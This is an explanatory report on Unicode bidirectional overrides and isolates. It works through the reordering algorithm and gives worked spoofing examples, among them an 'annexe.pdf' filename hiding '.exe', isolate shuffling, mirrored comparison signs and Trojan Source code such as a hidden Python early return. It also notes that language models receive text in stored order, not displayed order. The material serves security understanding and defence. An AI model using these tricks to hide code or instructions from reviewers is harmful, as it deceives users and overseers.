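# Unicode bidirectional overrides and isolates: how they reorder displayed text, and their use to deceive people and language models

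## Stored order, displayed order and the twelve direction controls

Bidirectional overrides and isolates are invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. They change the order in which text is displayed but not the order in which it is stored. The Unicode Consortium (2026), the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard, defines them for text that mixes right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic with left-to-right scripts such as Latin. Some mixed text appears garbled without them. They also allow someone to write a line that a person and a program read differently, which is why they appear in work on software security and, more recently, on language models.

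### From stored text to displayed text

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Capital T is U+0054, and the Hebrew letter shin is U+05E9. An encoding turns code points into the bytes stored in a text file. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for files and web pages, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, so the word "Times" becomes 54 69 6D 65 73. A Hebrew letter takes two bytes. The bytes don't record the letters' shapes, which come from a font, or their positions on the line. A program that displays text has to decode the bytes into code points, work out each character's position and draw the font's shape there.

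Stored order is the order of characters in memory, which Unicode calls logical order. Displayed order is their order on the screen. In English text, the first character in the file appears at the left, with the next one to its right. Hebrew is displayed from right to left. A file stores the word *shalom* in the order in which a person types and pronounces its letters, as shin (U+05E9), lamed (U+05DC), vav (U+05D5) and final mem (U+05DD), but shin appears at the right-hand end of the word on the screen.

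If a Hebrew page contained nothing but Hebrew letters, a program could simply fill each line from the right. Real pages contain digits and foreign words. Hebrew and Arabic readers write the digits of a number from left to right, and an English name inside a Hebrew sentence keeps its own direction, so a single line runs both ways. Unicode's documents illustrate this with English capitals standing for right-to-left letters and lower case for left-to-right ones:

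```
Stored:     car is THE CAR in arabic
Displayed:  car is RAC EHT in arabic

Stored:     he said "THE VALUES ARE 123, 456, 789, OK".
Displayed:  he said "KO ,789 ,456 ,123 ERA SEULAV EHT".

Stored:     IT IS A bmw 500, OK.
Displayed:  .KO ,bmw 500 A SI TI
```

In the line about values, a reader starts the quotation at the right and reaches 123 before 456, but the digits within each number still run left to right. The line about the car comes from a right-to-left paragraph. In it, "bmw 500" stays together and reads left to right, and the full stop appears at the far left, where the sentence ends.

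The rules that compute displayed order from stored order form the bidirectional algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium publishes as Unicode Standard Annex #9. The algorithm works from a direction type that Unicode assigns to every character. Letters are strong: they have a direction of their own. European and Arabic digits are weak, and spaces and many punctuation marks are neutral, which means that they take their direction from their surroundings. Usually this produces the right line with no help from the author. It fails most often where a neutral character sits on the boundary between two directions, as in this example from the annex:

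```
Stored:     he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.
Displayed:  he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.
Intended:   he said "!RETAW DEEN I", and expired.
```

The exclamation mark belongs to the Arabic quotation, but nothing in the stored text shows this. Because the mark sits between a right-to-left letter and English text, the algorithm gives it the direction of the whole paragraph. To display the line as intended in plain text, the author has to add an invisible character.

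The current edition of the annex is revision 52, dated 1 September 2026, for Unicode 18.0. The Unicode Consortium published *The Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) on 16 September. The controls and the advice on using them are unchanged from revision 51, which the Unicode Consortium (2025) issued for Unicode 17.0. The Consortium's draft release page, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), lists no significant changes to the annex, though revision 52 adds a small clarification that the digits of some scripts are strong characters. The weak digits are mainly the European and Arabic ones, and the annex's summary of character types classes most other digits as strong left-to-right characters.

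### The twelve controls

Twelve invisible characters, called "direction controls" in this report, influence the bidirectional algorithm. Examples show their abbreviations in square brackets.

| Control | Code point | Full name | Purpose | Closing character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM | U+200E | Left-to-right mark | Acts as an invisible left-to-right letter | None needed |
| RLM | U+200F | Right-to-left mark | Acts as an invisible right-to-left letter of a non-Arabic script | None needed |
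| ALM | U+061C | Arabic letter mark | Acts as an invisible Arabic letter | None needed |
| LRE | U+202A | Left-to-right embedding | Opens a left-to-right span that interacts with the text around it | PDF |
| RLE | U+202B | Right-to-left embedding | Opens a right-to-left span that interacts with the text around it | PDF |
| LRO | U+202D | Left-to-right override | Forces every following character to count as left-to-right | PDF |
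| RLO | U+202E | Right-to-left override | Forces every following character to count as right-to-left | PDF |
| PDF | U+202C | Pop directional formatting | Closes the latest open embedding or override | (closes others) |
| LRI | U+2066 | Left-to-right isolate | Opens a left-to-right span separate from its surroundings | PDI |
| RLI | U+2067 | Right-to-left isolate | Opens a right-to-left span separate from its surroundings | PDI |
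| FSI | U+2068 | First strong isolate | Opens a separate span that takes its direction from its first strong character | PDI |
| PDI | U+2069 | Pop directional isolate | Closes the latest open isolate, with any embedding or override still open inside it | (closes others) |

PDF here has nothing to do with the file format. In UTF-8 each of these characters takes three bytes, except ALM, which takes two.

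The marks have the weakest effect of the twelve controls. Each behaves like an invisible letter of its direction. If an author puts an RLM after the exclamation mark in the example above, the line displays as intended, because the exclamation mark then has right-to-left characters on both sides.

Embeddings, overrides and isolates act on a span of text. An embedding sets the base direction of its span but lets the letters inside keep their own directions, so English inside a right-to-left embedding still reads left to right. An override forces the characters in its span into one direction. Under RLO, even Latin letters and digits count as right-to-left characters, so "[RLO]abc[PDF]" appears as "cba". An isolate affects its contents as an embedding does, but the algorithm treats the whole span as one neutral character when ordering the surrounding text. Writers can nest all three, and the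 algorithm tracks the nesting by giving each character a number called its embedding level.

If an author leaves out the closing character, the control acts until the end of the paragraph, where the algorithm closes every open span, so it cannot affect the next paragraph. Programs differ in what they count as a paragraph. The character U+2029 ends one and the line separator U+2028 does not, while an ordinary newline may do either, depending on the application. In a plain-text editor that ends a paragraph at each newline, a stray RLO disturbs one line. In a word processor, it can disturb a paragraph that fills half a page. On a web page, the controls do not act across the boundaries of block elements such as paragraphs and headings, according to the World Wide Web Consortium's guide *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text*.

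The Unicode Consortium warns in the annex that the paired controls introduce state into plain text, and that a program that edits the text without tracking that state can accidentally change how large portions of it appear, for instance by deleting a PDF character. For this reason, the Consortium recommends using the marks where they suffice, and using HTML and CSS instead of the paired controls on web pages.

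### Why the controls exist

Davis (1999), in *Unicode 3.0 Bidirectional Algorithm*, a draft of what later became Annex #9, listed seven controls: LRM, RLM, the two embeddings, the two overrides and PDF. The draft gave part numbers as a use for the overrides, as the annex still does. A part number may mix Latin letters, digits and Hebrew letters, and its manufacturer may want all of it to run from right to left. Without an override, the algorithm splits the part number by script, so one stored as "ab12CD", with capitals standing for Hebrew letters, appears in an English paragraph as "ab12DC". If it is stored with an override, as "[RLO]ab12CD[PDF]", it appears as "DC21ba".

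That need is narrow, but overrides are unusually powerful. They can make any text appear backwards, including text with no Hebrew or Arabic in it, whereas embeddings and isolates cannot reverse even an English word. Davis included no security warning in his passage on overrides. The current annex says they are "to be avoided wherever possible, because of security concerns", and refers readers to a separate Unicode report on security. The consortium has still kept them for the special cases.

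Isolates have a different history, which starts with software that assembles text from pieces. A library's website may take a book's title from a database and insert it into a ready-made sentence, or template, in front of a price or a date. Neither the author of the title nor the author of the template can know what will stand next to what. The annex shows the trouble with a title that is mostly right-to-left and sits in an English sentence, first with an embedding around it and then with an isolate:

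```
Stored:     it is called "[RLE]AN INTRODUCTION TO java[PDF]" - $19.95 in hardcover.
Displayed:  it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.
```

Stored:     it is called "[RLI]AN INTRODUCTION TO java[PDI]" - $19.95 in hardcover.
Displayed:  it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover.
```

With the embedding, the price moves to the front of the title. An embedding affects the surrounding text much as a strong right-to-left letter would, and a number that follows such a letter, with only neutral characters between them, joins the right-to-left run. An isolate counts as neutral, so the price has no right-to-left run to join. *A Proposal for Bidi Isolates in Unicode* (Lanin, Davis and Pournader, 2012) gives a simpler case, a Hebrew article title followed by a hyphen and "14 July 2012". The "14" moved to the left of the title while "July 2012" stayed on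 its right, and wrapping the title in RLE and PDF did not change the display. The W3C's example is a search result in which a Hebrew phrase is followed by the number of times it occurs on the page.

Before isolates existed, a careful programmer could still get such lines right, but it took some work. According to Lanin and colleagues, the program had to determine the direction of the title, often by examining its letters, and wrap the title in the matching embedding. It then had to find the direction of the surrounding text, which might not be available to the code inserting the title, and add an LRM or RLM after the title to restore that direction. With FSI and PDI, the program can wrap every insertion of unknown direction in the same two characters. FSI sets the direction from the first strong character, a method that is not infallible, according to the annex. For example, a Hebrew title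 that begins with an English brand name would be treated as left-to-right.

Unicode 6.3 added isolates in 2013, shortly after HTML and CSS had acquired them. Lanin and colleagues had pointed out that plain text had no equivalent, so copying from a web page lost the information, and that browser makers who had built isolates on top of the old algorithm had bugs they found very hard to fix. The consortium added new characters rather than change the meaning of LRE and RLE because existing documents relied on the old behaviour. It also gave isolates their own closing character. If they had used PDF, an older program that ignored the unfamiliar opening character would have treated PDF as closing an embedding outside the isolate.

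A PDI also closes any override left open inside its isolate. In the proposal's example, "[RLI][RLO][PDI] the end", the last two words display normally; without the isolate they would display as "dne eht". This is a useful safeguard against mistakes for a website that inserts names typed by strangers. It is weaker against deliberate attacks, because a name that contains a PDI ends the isolate early, and any controls after it affect the rest of the paragraph. The website would also have to remove or balance the controls in the name.

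A direction control by itself is therefore weak evidence of anyone's intentions. A Persian title in a tooltip, a Hebrew sentence with an English product name, or a database export may contain them for legitimate reasons. The annex recommends that software insert them when it converts marked-up text to plain text, for example on copy and paste, so a person may end up with a few in their text without knowing it.

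### Who receives which order

The annex limits the controls to display. Programs should ignore them for every other purpose, including comparing texts, finding word boundaries, parsing sentences or formulas, and interpreting numbers. Davis's 1999 draft contains the same rule in nearly the same words.

This rule is sensible for honest text, since adjusting the layout of a Hebrew invoice should not change the sum an accounting program calculates. But it also means that text can be displayed in one order and processed in another even when every program behaves correctly. One program can obey an RLO when it draws a line while another ignores it when parsing the same line, and both comply with the annex. Many programs do not fully comply. For example, software that compares texts code point by code point treats "abc" and "[RLO]abc[PDF]" as different because the first has three code points and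 the second has five.

A person sees "[RLO]abc[PDF]" as "cba" on screen if the program displaying it implements the algorithm. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, processes the characters in their stored order, a, b, c, with a control on either side. The Trojan Source attack exploits this difference by making source code display as a different valid program from the one the compiler builds. A language model that receives text also gets the stored order, because its tokeniser, the program that splits text into the numbered units a model processes, works from that order, although other software may have deleted the controls beforehand. A model that receives an image of the page gets the displayed order. The image shows "cba" and contains no code points, so the model cannot recover the stored order or the controls from it with certainty.

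An assistant can receive either the stored text or the displayed text, depending on how the line reaches it. Copying "cba" from the screen and pasting it into a chat window normally passes on the stored characters, including the direction controls, while a screenshot passes on only what was displayed.

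## How the Unicode rules reorder a line: overrides and isolates compared

The bidirectional algorithm gives every character in a paragraph a number, its embedding level, and then reverses stretches of each line according to those numbers. Text at an even level runs left to right, and text at an odd level runs right to left. English in an English paragraph has level 0, and Hebrew or Arabic inside it has level 1. The annex that the Unicode Consortium (2026) publishes shows this with a familiar line, in which capitals again stand for right-to-left letters:

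```
Stored:     car is THE CAR in arabic
Level:      000000011111110000000000
Displayed:  car is RAC EHT in arabic
```

The algorithm reverses the seven characters at level 1 and leaves the rest in place. The space between THE and CAR is neutral, but it gets level 1 because there are right-to-left letters on both sides of it. Much of the algorithm deals with characters like that space. The annex labels its rules by letter and number: P for the paragraph, X for the direction controls, W for weak characters such as digits, N for neutral characters, I for a last adjustment of the levels, and L for the line.

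### The paragraph level and the stack

Rules P2 and P3 set the level of the whole paragraph. The algorithm looks for the first strong character and sets the level to 1 if that character is right-to-left. If the character is left-to-right, or if it finds none, the level is 0. The search skips the contents of isolates but not those of embeddings and overrides. A paragraph that consists of a single isolate therefore gets level 0, even if the isolate contains only Hebrew.

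The direction controls come next. Rules X1 to X8 go through the paragraph once, in stored order, and record the open spans on a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes entries only at the top. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm* (2018), a draft of the annex for Unicode 11, spells out each step, and the 2026 edition has the same rule numbers. Each entry on the stack holds a level, an override status, and a note of whether an isolate opened it. The bottom entry holds the paragraph level and no override. Every opening control adds an entry:

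| Control | Level of the new entry | Override | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLE | Next odd number | None | No |
| LRE | Next even number | None | No |
| RLO | Next odd number | Right-to-left | No |
| LRO | Next even number | Left-to-right | No |
| RLI | Next odd number | None | Yes |
| LRI | Next even number | None | Yes |
| FSI | As RLI or LRI, depending on the first strong character inside | None | Yes |

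RLE raises the current level to the smallest odd number above it, from 0 to 1 and from either 1 or 2 to 3.

Rule X6 gives each ordinary character the level of the top entry. If that entry has an override, the rule also changes the character's type, and the later rules use the new type. A PDF removes the top entry unless that entry belongs to an isolate or to the paragraph. A PDI removes the entry of the isolate it closes and any entries above that one.

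An override does not affect the text inside an embedding or isolate nested within it. The embedding or isolate adds a stack entry with no override, so its contents keep their own directions until it closes. For example, "[RLO]abc[LRI]def[PDI]ghi[PDF]" displays as "ihgdefcba", with "def" still in its original order.

The controls can raise the level to at most 125, a limit the Consortium guarantees will not change. Sixty-three nested right-to-left isolates reach it, because each one raises the level to the next odd number. Further opening controls leave the level as it is. The Consortium considers 125 far more than anyone needs, but warns that software which wraps inserted text in unnecessary isolates can exceed the limit. The innermost isolates then stop working, and the text may display incorrectly.

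Once every character has a level, rule X9 removes the embedding and override controls, along with PDF. The isolate controls stay in the line as invisible neutral characters, with the same level as the text outside the isolate.

### Digits, spaces and punctuation

The algorithm then works out the directions of weak and neutral characters, one stretch of same-level text at a time. It treats the text before and after an isolate as parts of the same stretch. At each end of a stretch, it assumes an imaginary strong character, which is right-to-left if the higher of the two levels that meet there is odd and left-to-right if it is even.

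In the earlier example of a book title and its price, the embedding put the title at level 1, so the rules treated the stretch of text containing the price as if a right-to-left character came just before it, and the price joined the title. With an isolate, that stretch begins at "it is called", so the nearest strong character before the price is an English letter.

The W rules deal mainly with numbers. A currency sign next to a European digit becomes part of the number (W5), as does a single full stop or comma between two digits (W4), so "$19.95" moves as one unit. Other separators, such as a comma followed by a space, become neutral (W6). A European number counts as left-to-right text if the nearest strong character before it is left-to-right (W7). After a right-to-left letter, it remains a number and moves as a unit within the right-to-left text.

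Rule W2 reclassifies European digits as Arabic numbers when they follow an Arabic letter, but not when they follow a Hebrew one. Rule W4 joins a plus or minus sign only to European numbers. In a left-to-right paragraph, "10-5" therefore keeps its order after a Hebrew letter but displays as "5-10" after an Arabic one. Unicode has both ALM and RLM because of this difference.

The rules resolve neutral characters last, starting with paired brackets. N0 gives both brackets of a pair the same direction. If a strong character between them matches the direction of the level, both brackets take that direction. If the text between them runs only the other way, they take that opposite direction when the text before the pair also runs that way, and otherwise take the direction of the level. N1 then gives a neutral character the direction of its neighbours if the text on both sides runs the same way,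 counting anything still classed as a number as right-to-left. N2 gives any remaining neutral character the direction of its level.

### The final levels and the reversal

Every character now counts as left-to-right, right-to-left or a number. Rules I1 and I2 raise some of the levels to match:

| Character | At an even level | At an odd level |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Unchanged | Up one |
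| Right-to-left | Up one | Unchanged |
| Number | Up two | Up one |

Left-to-right characters and numbers always end up at an even level, and right-to-left characters at an odd one. For instance, a Latin letter inside a right-to-left span starts at level 1, and rule I2 moves it to level 2.

Rule L2 then reorders the line. For each level from the highest on the line down to the lowest odd level, it reverses every unbroken stretch of characters at that level or above. Because the last pass is always at an odd level, characters at even levels are reversed an even number of times and read forwards, while those at odd levels are reversed an odd number of times and read backwards. The effect of an override or isolate on Latin text therefore depends on whether it leaves the letters at an odd or an even level.

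### An override: letters in reverse

Take a file that someone has named "ann", then an RLO, then "fdp.exe". The first strong character is the Latin letter a, so the paragraph level is 0. RLO adds an entry at level 1 with a right-to-left override, and rule X6 changes the next seven characters, including the full stop, into right-to-left characters. Rule I2 leaves right-to-left characters at level 1 where they are, so L2 reverses them once:

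```
Stored:           a n n [RLO] f d p . e x e
Level:            0 0 0       1 1 1 1 1 1 1
Reverse level 1:  a n n       e x e . p d f
Displayed:        annexe.pdf
```

The stored name still ends in "exe", the extension of a Windows program, while the displayed name ends in "pdf". Attackers have used such names to spread malware. The name needs no Pop Directional Formatting (PDF) character to close the override, since the override ends with the paragraph.

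An embedding in the same place would have no visible effect. With RLE instead of RLO, the letters keep their left-to-right type, I2 raises their level from 1 to 2, and L2 reverses them twice, which restores their original order. The full stop has Latin letters on both sides, so it takes their direction. The name displays as "annfdp.exe".

### One isolate: letters unchanged

An isolate leaves a Latin word as it was, for the same reason. The paragraph level of "[RLI]abc[PDI]" is 0, since P2 skips the contents of the isolate. RLI adds an entry at level 1 with no override, and I2 raises the three letters to level 2:

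```
Stored:                      [RLI] a b c [PDI]
Level from the stack:          0   1 1 1   0
Final level:                   0   2 2 2   0
Reverse level 2:             [RLI] c b a [PDI]
Reverse levels 1 and above:  [RLI] a b c [PDI]
Displayed:                   abc
```

This contradicts Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, the paper that introduced the attack of that name. Its first example of reordering uses the same sequence and gives the displayed text as "c b a". That would be right if a, b and c stood for Hebrew or Arabic letters, but it does not follow from the rules for Latin ones. Reversing Latin letters requires an override. In "[RLI][RLO]abc[PDI]", the letters end up at level 3 as right-to-left characters, L2 reverses them three times, and "cba" appears. The paper's table of controls describes RLI as forcing the text after it to be treated as right-to-left, which is what RLO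 does.

The mistake does not affect the attack, because attackers can move text in other ways. But it could mislead someone who uses the example to test an editor. An editor that follows the Unicode rules shows "abc", so the tester might conclude that the editor ignores isolates and that nobody can use them to reorder its text.

### Nested isolates: blocks in a new order

The next example in the paper is correct. It places two left-to-right isolates inside a right-to-left one, and Boucher and Anderson call the technique isolate shuffling. The outer RLI opens level 1. Each inner LRI opens level 2, where Latin letters stay, because the level is already even. The inner controls themselves remain at level 1 as neutral characters, and they take the right-to-left direction of that level:

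```
Stored:                      [RLI] [LRI] a b c [PDI] [LRI] d e f [PDI] [PDI]
Final level:                   0     1   2 2 2   1     1   2 2 2   1     0
Reverse level 2:             [RLI] [LRI] c b a [PDI] [LRI] f e d [PDI] [PDI]
Reverse levels 1 and above:  [RLI] [PDI] d e f [LRI] [PDI] a b c [LRI] [PDI]
Displayed:                   defabc
```

(If the line ends here, rule L1 resets the inner PDI at the end from 1 to 0, along with any trailing spaces, and the display stays the same.)

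The first pass reverses each block, and the second reverses the entire contents of the outer isolate, which restores the order of the letters within each block but swaps the blocks. Blocks that are words or pieces of program code therefore remain readable in their new positions.

Overrides and isolates are therefore useful for different kinds of deception. An override reverses the characters in its span, so someone who wants "pdf" to appear has to store "fdp", a backwards word that a program or a careful reader of the code points might detect. Nested isolates change the order of blocks but leave the contents of each block readable, so both the stored and the displayed text can consist of ordinary words. A single isolate cannot reverse a Latin word, but an author can reverse one by wrapping each letter in its own LRI and PDI inside one RLI, which makes each letter a separate block. This takes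 two controls per letter plus the outer pair.

Embeddings are less suited to swapping blocks of text. If an author replaces every isolate in the example with an embedding of the same direction, the result, "[RLE][LRE]abc[PDF][LRE]def[PDF][PDF]", displays as "abcdef". Rule X9 discards the controls between the two blocks, leaving six adjacent letters at level 2, which L2 treats as one stretch. Isolates keep blocks apart because their controls stay in the line. An author can still swap the blocks with an embedding by putting an RLM between them, so "[RLE]abc[RLM]def[PDF]" displays as "defabc". A filter that removed only overrides and isolates would leave this reordering in place.

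Boucher and Anderson write that layers of LRI and RLI allow "near-arbitrary reordering" of a string, but the rules make some orders impossible. Any two stretches that L2 reverses are either nested or separate, so a line can be rearranged only by keeping or reversing the order of neighbouring blocks at each layer of nesting. Mathematicians call the resulting orders separable permutations. Nested isolates can produce all six orders of three blocks, but only 22 of the 24 orders of four. Blocks stored as a, b, c, d cannot appear as b, d, a, c or as c, a, d, b on a single line, whichever controls the author uses. The share of orders that can be produced falls quickly as the number of blocks grows. For ten different blocks it is 206,098 out of 3,628,800, or about 6 per cent. An attacker still has a great deal of freedom, because they need only one useful order and can also choose where to cut the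 text and what the stored version contains.

### Mirrored characters

Some characters change shape as well as position. Unicode encodes an opening parenthesis, not a left-hand one, despite the character's official name, and in right-to-left text an opening parenthesis has to curve the other way. Under rule L4, a program displays the mirror image of a character if the character's final direction is right-to-left and Unicode lists it as mirrored. Brackets, braces and the signs for "less than" and "greater than" are on that list. A brace at the end of a right-to-left isolate shows the rule at work:

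```
Stored:                      [RLI] a b c { [PDI]
Final level:                   0   2 2 2 1   0
Reverse level 2:             [RLI] c b a { [PDI]
Reverse levels 1 and above:  [RLI] { a b c [PDI]
Mirror at odd levels:        [RLI] } a b c [PDI]
Displayed:                   }abc
```

The brace follows a Latin letter, but the end of the isolate counts as right-to-left, so rule N1 does not apply and rule N2 gives the brace the right-to-left direction of level 1. The opening brace stored after the letters therefore appears before them as a closing brace.

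Boucher and Anderson say that punctuation is mirrored in "right-to-left settings", and they use this in one of their attacks on source code. More precisely, whether a character is mirrored depends on its own final level. In "[RLI]a{b[PDI]", the brace takes the direction of the Latin letters on either side, so it moves up to level 2 and keeps its usual shape. An attacker who wants a mirrored brace has to put it next to right-to-left text, at the edge of the span, or under an override.

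Mirroring normally preserves the meaning of reordered text. An RLO displays "a<b" as "b>a", which is the same statement read from the other end. But mirroring changes the meaning when it affects the sign and the text around it stays in place. In "a [RLI]<[PDI] b", the sign is alone in its isolate and ends up at level 1, so the line displays as "a > b", which appears to be the opposite comparison. Boucher and Anderson single out these signs, and the doubled versions that many programming languages use for shifting bits, as especially insidious.

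### Reordering with one mark, or with no control at all

The marks LRM, RLM and ALM open no span, and it is easy to think of them as harmless. In many places they are, because an RLM between two English words changes nothing in a left-to-right paragraph. Before a number it can change a calculation:

```
Stored:     x = [RLM]10 - 5
Level:      0000  1  221112
Displayed:  x = 5 - 10
```

The RLM is the nearest strong character before both numbers, so they remain numbers and rise to level 2. Rule N1 treats numbers as right-to-left, so the minus sign and spaces between them go to level 1. Rule L2 then swaps the operands.

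A real right-to-left letter has the same effect, and a line that contains one needs no direction control. The Unicode Consortium demonstrates this in the annex with a line of program code, "x + tav == 1", which tests whether the sum of x and a variable called tav equals 1. In a second version, the programmer has named the variable in Hebrew, with the two letters tav and vav. With capitals T and V for those letters, the second line becomes:

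```
Stored:     x + TV == 1
Level:      00001111112
Displayed:  x + 1 == VT
```

A reader sees a comparison between x + 1 and the variable, but the compiler adds the variable to x and compares the sum with 1. Everything from the Hebrew letters through the number 1 is displayed right to left, because no left-to-right letter comes in between. An author who knows Hebrew could write this line without meaning to deceive anyone, and a search for the twelve direction controls would not find it.

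The same stored line displays correctly in a right-to-left paragraph, as "1 == VT + x", which a Hebrew reader reads from the right. If the programmer swaps the two terms of the sum, the line displays incorrectly in a right-to-left paragraph. "TV + x == 1" appears as "x == 1 + VT", which someone reading from the right reads as "TV + 1 == x".

Several other cases in the annex are accidents of this kind. One is a row of links at the foot of a web page, separated by hyphens. Two of the links should read "advertising programs" and "business solutions", but a translator has put everything into Hebrew or Arabic except "programs" and "business". The hyphen between the two English words joins them into one left-to-right block, so the links appear as "advertising business" and "programs solutions". Similarly, two neighbouring Hebrew labels in a web address's domain name appear in reverse order in an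 English paragraph, which matters because the order of the labels determines which site the address leads to.

Digits make it possible for parts of two fields to trade places across a separator. The following path has two fields between its slashes, and the paragraph runs right to left:

```
Stored:     /0AB1ab2/3cd4CD5/
Displayed:  /5DC1ab2/3cd4BA0/
```

Each displayed field combines half of one stored field with half of the other. The Latin letters, the digits next to them and the slash in the middle all get level 2, so they keep their order as a single block. The rest of the path runs right to left around that block.

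### Why programs display the same text differently

All these results assume a program that implements every rule. Unicode does not require this. The Unicode Consortium expected conforming programs to fall into four classes, according to which controls they support, and the classes give different results for the examples above. The table assumes that a program displays nothing for a control it does not support:

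| Stored text | No right-to-left display | Basic rules and marks | Also embeddings and overrides | All twelve controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann[RLO]fdp.exe | annfdp.exe | annfdp.exe | annexe.pdf | annexe.pdf |
| [RLI][LRI]abc[PDI][LRI]def[PDI][PDI] | abcdef | abcdef | abcdef | defabc |
| x = [RLM]10 - 5 | x = 10 - 5 | x = 5 - 10 | x = 5 - 10 | x = 5 - 10 |
| x + TV == 1 | (does not handle Hebrew) | x + 1 == VT | x + 1 == VT | x + 1 == VT |

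An attack with isolates therefore works in fewer programs than one with overrides. A person who checks a suspicious line in an old or simple program may see the text in its stored order and think nothing is wrong.

Software that predates Unicode 6.3 also lacks the bracket rule, N0, which was introduced with the isolates. With the rule, a right-to-left paragraph that contains an Arabic word followed by "book(s)" displays correctly as "book(s) CIBARA". Without it, the closing bracket takes the direction of the paragraph, moves to the far left and is mirrored, which produces "(book(s CIBARA". The Consortium acknowledges that some text looked right only under the older rules. Its online demonstration of the algorithm still runs the rules of version 6.2, so it gives wrong results for isolates. The Consortium also provides reference programs in C and Java and two files of conformance tests, one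 of which covers every sequence of up to four character types.

The algorithm is also hard to implement. In *Proposal for amendments to UAX #9*, Goregaokar (2023) called it "a rather complicated beast" in which distant passages change each other's meaning, and asked the Consortium to fix a bug in the specification. He is now one of the annex's two editors.

Even two programs that implement the rules perfectly can display the same text in different orders if their windows differ in width, as on a phone and a desktop computer. The L rules apply to one line at a time, after the program has decided where each line ends. Suppose a right-to-left isolate contains two left-to-right isolates, the first with the words "first clause" and the second with "second clause". In a wide window, they appear on one line as "second clause first clause". If the window is so narrow that the line breaks between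 them, "first clause" appears on the upper line and "second clause" below it, which is the stored order.

Finally, the annex lets programs depart from the basic rules in six ways, which it calls higher-level protocols:

| Protocol | What a program may do |
|---|---|
| HL1 | Set the paragraph level itself instead of looking for the first strong character |
| HL2 | Decide for itself whether digits count as European or Arabic numbers |
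| HL3 | Produce the effect of embeddings, overrides or isolates from markup or a style sheet |
| HL4 | Divide structured text into segments and apply the algorithm to each one separately |
| HL5 | Treat a piece of text as if particular characters stood before or after it |
| HL6 | Mirror additional characters, for example in historic scripts or mathematics |

Under HL1, a program with an Arabic or Hebrew interface may give every paragraph level 1, which makes "Hello, world!" display as "!Hello, world". On Unicode's mailing list, Ken Whistler, who later helped to maintain the annex, argued that a plain string does not contain its author's intended direction, and that markup or another protocol must supply it. Berger (2018), whose complaint had started the exchange, replied that he believed this description was inaccurate. If Whistler is right, the author of a plain-text message cannot be sure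 how a line will appear, even if every program follows the standard.

The attack examples depend on HL1 to different degrees. The override in the file name works in both left-to-right and right-to-left paragraphs. At paragraph level 1, "ann" has level 2 and "fdp.exe" has level 3, and after three passes the name still appears as "annexe.pdf". The shuffled isolates also display the same way in both, because all their levels rise together. Lines that rely on the surrounding text, such as the one with the Hebrew variable name, display in a different order when the paragraph direction changes.

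Under HL3, a web page can reorder text that contains no direction controls. A CSS rule that sets the direction to right-to-left and overrides the characters' types has the same effect as RLO. According to the annex, programs generally do not turn direction attributes into the equivalent controls when they convert a page to plain text. Without those controls, the copy keeps the characters in their stored order and has no record that the page reordered them.

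HL4 would prevent the misleading display of the Hebrew variable name. An editor that treats each name, operator and number as a separate segment, and lays the segments out from left to right, keeps the variable between the plus sign and the equals signs. The 2018 draft discouraged all higher-level protocols, warning that they cause trouble when programs exchange text and can lead to security problems. The current edition repeats the warning about exchange but recommends the protocols where the order of the segments matters more than the order of display, including in source code. The Consortium has since published a separate display rule for editors. But an editor that shows a program as ordinary plain text still conforms to the annex, and it displays every reordering described above.

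## Demonstrations in source code: the Trojan Source attack

Boucher and Anderson, of the University of Cambridge, disclosed the Trojan Source attack on 1 November 2021 in a notice on Openwall (2021), a website for open-source security. An expanded version of their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. They say the idea grew out of experiments in which they used direction controls to disrupt language-processing software.

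Boucher and Anderson demonstrate the attack with a collection of short programs. Anyone with the right versions of the software can read one of the programs, run it, and see that it behaves differently from the code on screen. In an appendix on reproducing the work, they estimate that checking the C examples takes ten minutes.

Security researchers already knew that someone who controls a compiler can make it produce programs that do not match their source code. A Trojan Source attacker changes only the source code, and the compiler works as intended.

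### How one program can display as another

Interpreters, which run source code directly, read it in stored order, as compilers do. In most languages, direction controls in the middle of ordinary code cause a syntax error, so an attacker cannot put them just anywhere in a file.

In most languages, this restriction does not apply inside comments and strings, which can contain almost any character, including direction controls. A comment is a note for human readers that the compiler skips. A string is text, usually in quotation marks, that the program uses as data. In its later technical standard on source code, the Unicode Consortium notes that most of the display problems it describes remain even if programmers use non-ASCII characters only in strings and comments.

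The compiler and the bidirectional algorithm also divide the text differently, as a GCC compiler developer at the software company Red Hat explains (Red Hat, 2022). A C compiler uses the marks that open and close comments and strings. The bidirectional algorithm works on paragraphs and lines, and treats those marks as ordinary punctuation. A control left open at the end of a comment therefore continues to reorder the code that follows, up to the end of the line. It can also move the mark that ends the comment.

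Most ways of reordering a line of code would produce nonsense that a reviewer would notice. Boucher and Anderson point out that an attacker can choose a reordering whose displayed form is also valid code, which they describe as turning program A into an anagram, program B. In *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*, Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022) define the exploit as one in which the developer sees a different sequence of tokens from the one the compiler processes. Tokens are the words and symbols into which a compiler divides code.

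In an editor that ends a paragraph at every newline, an attacker has to put separate controls on each line they want to reorder. Each control also has to be inside a comment or string, so the attacker usually cannot close it after that comment or string ends. In all of the examples below, at least one control is still open at that point.

### The early return in Python

In an early return, the word "return" appears to be part of a comment but is a real instruction that ends the function. Boucher and Anderson's example is a Python function that subtracts money from a bank account. Python programmers usually describe a function in a docstring, a text between triple quotation marks at its start, and the attack uses this text. In an adaptation of the example that tinvaan (2024) posted on GitHub, the line is:

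```
Stored:     ''' Subtract funds from bank account then [RLI]''' ;return
Displayed:  ''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''
```

The displayed line is a harmless description. In the stored line, the docstring ends before the semicolon, and "return" is a separate instruction. The security company Kaspersky similarly describes the original example as using an RLI to move the mark that ends the comment from the middle of the line to the end.

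The first strong character is the S of "Subtract", so the paragraph has level 0. RLI opens a span at level 1. The quotation marks, space and semicolon after it are neutral characters between the start of that span, which counts as right-to-left, and the Latin letters of "return". Because the two sides differ, rule N2 gives these characters the right-to-left direction of level 1. The letters of "return" are left-to-right, so rule I2 raises them to level 2:

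```
Stored:                      then [RLI]''' ;return
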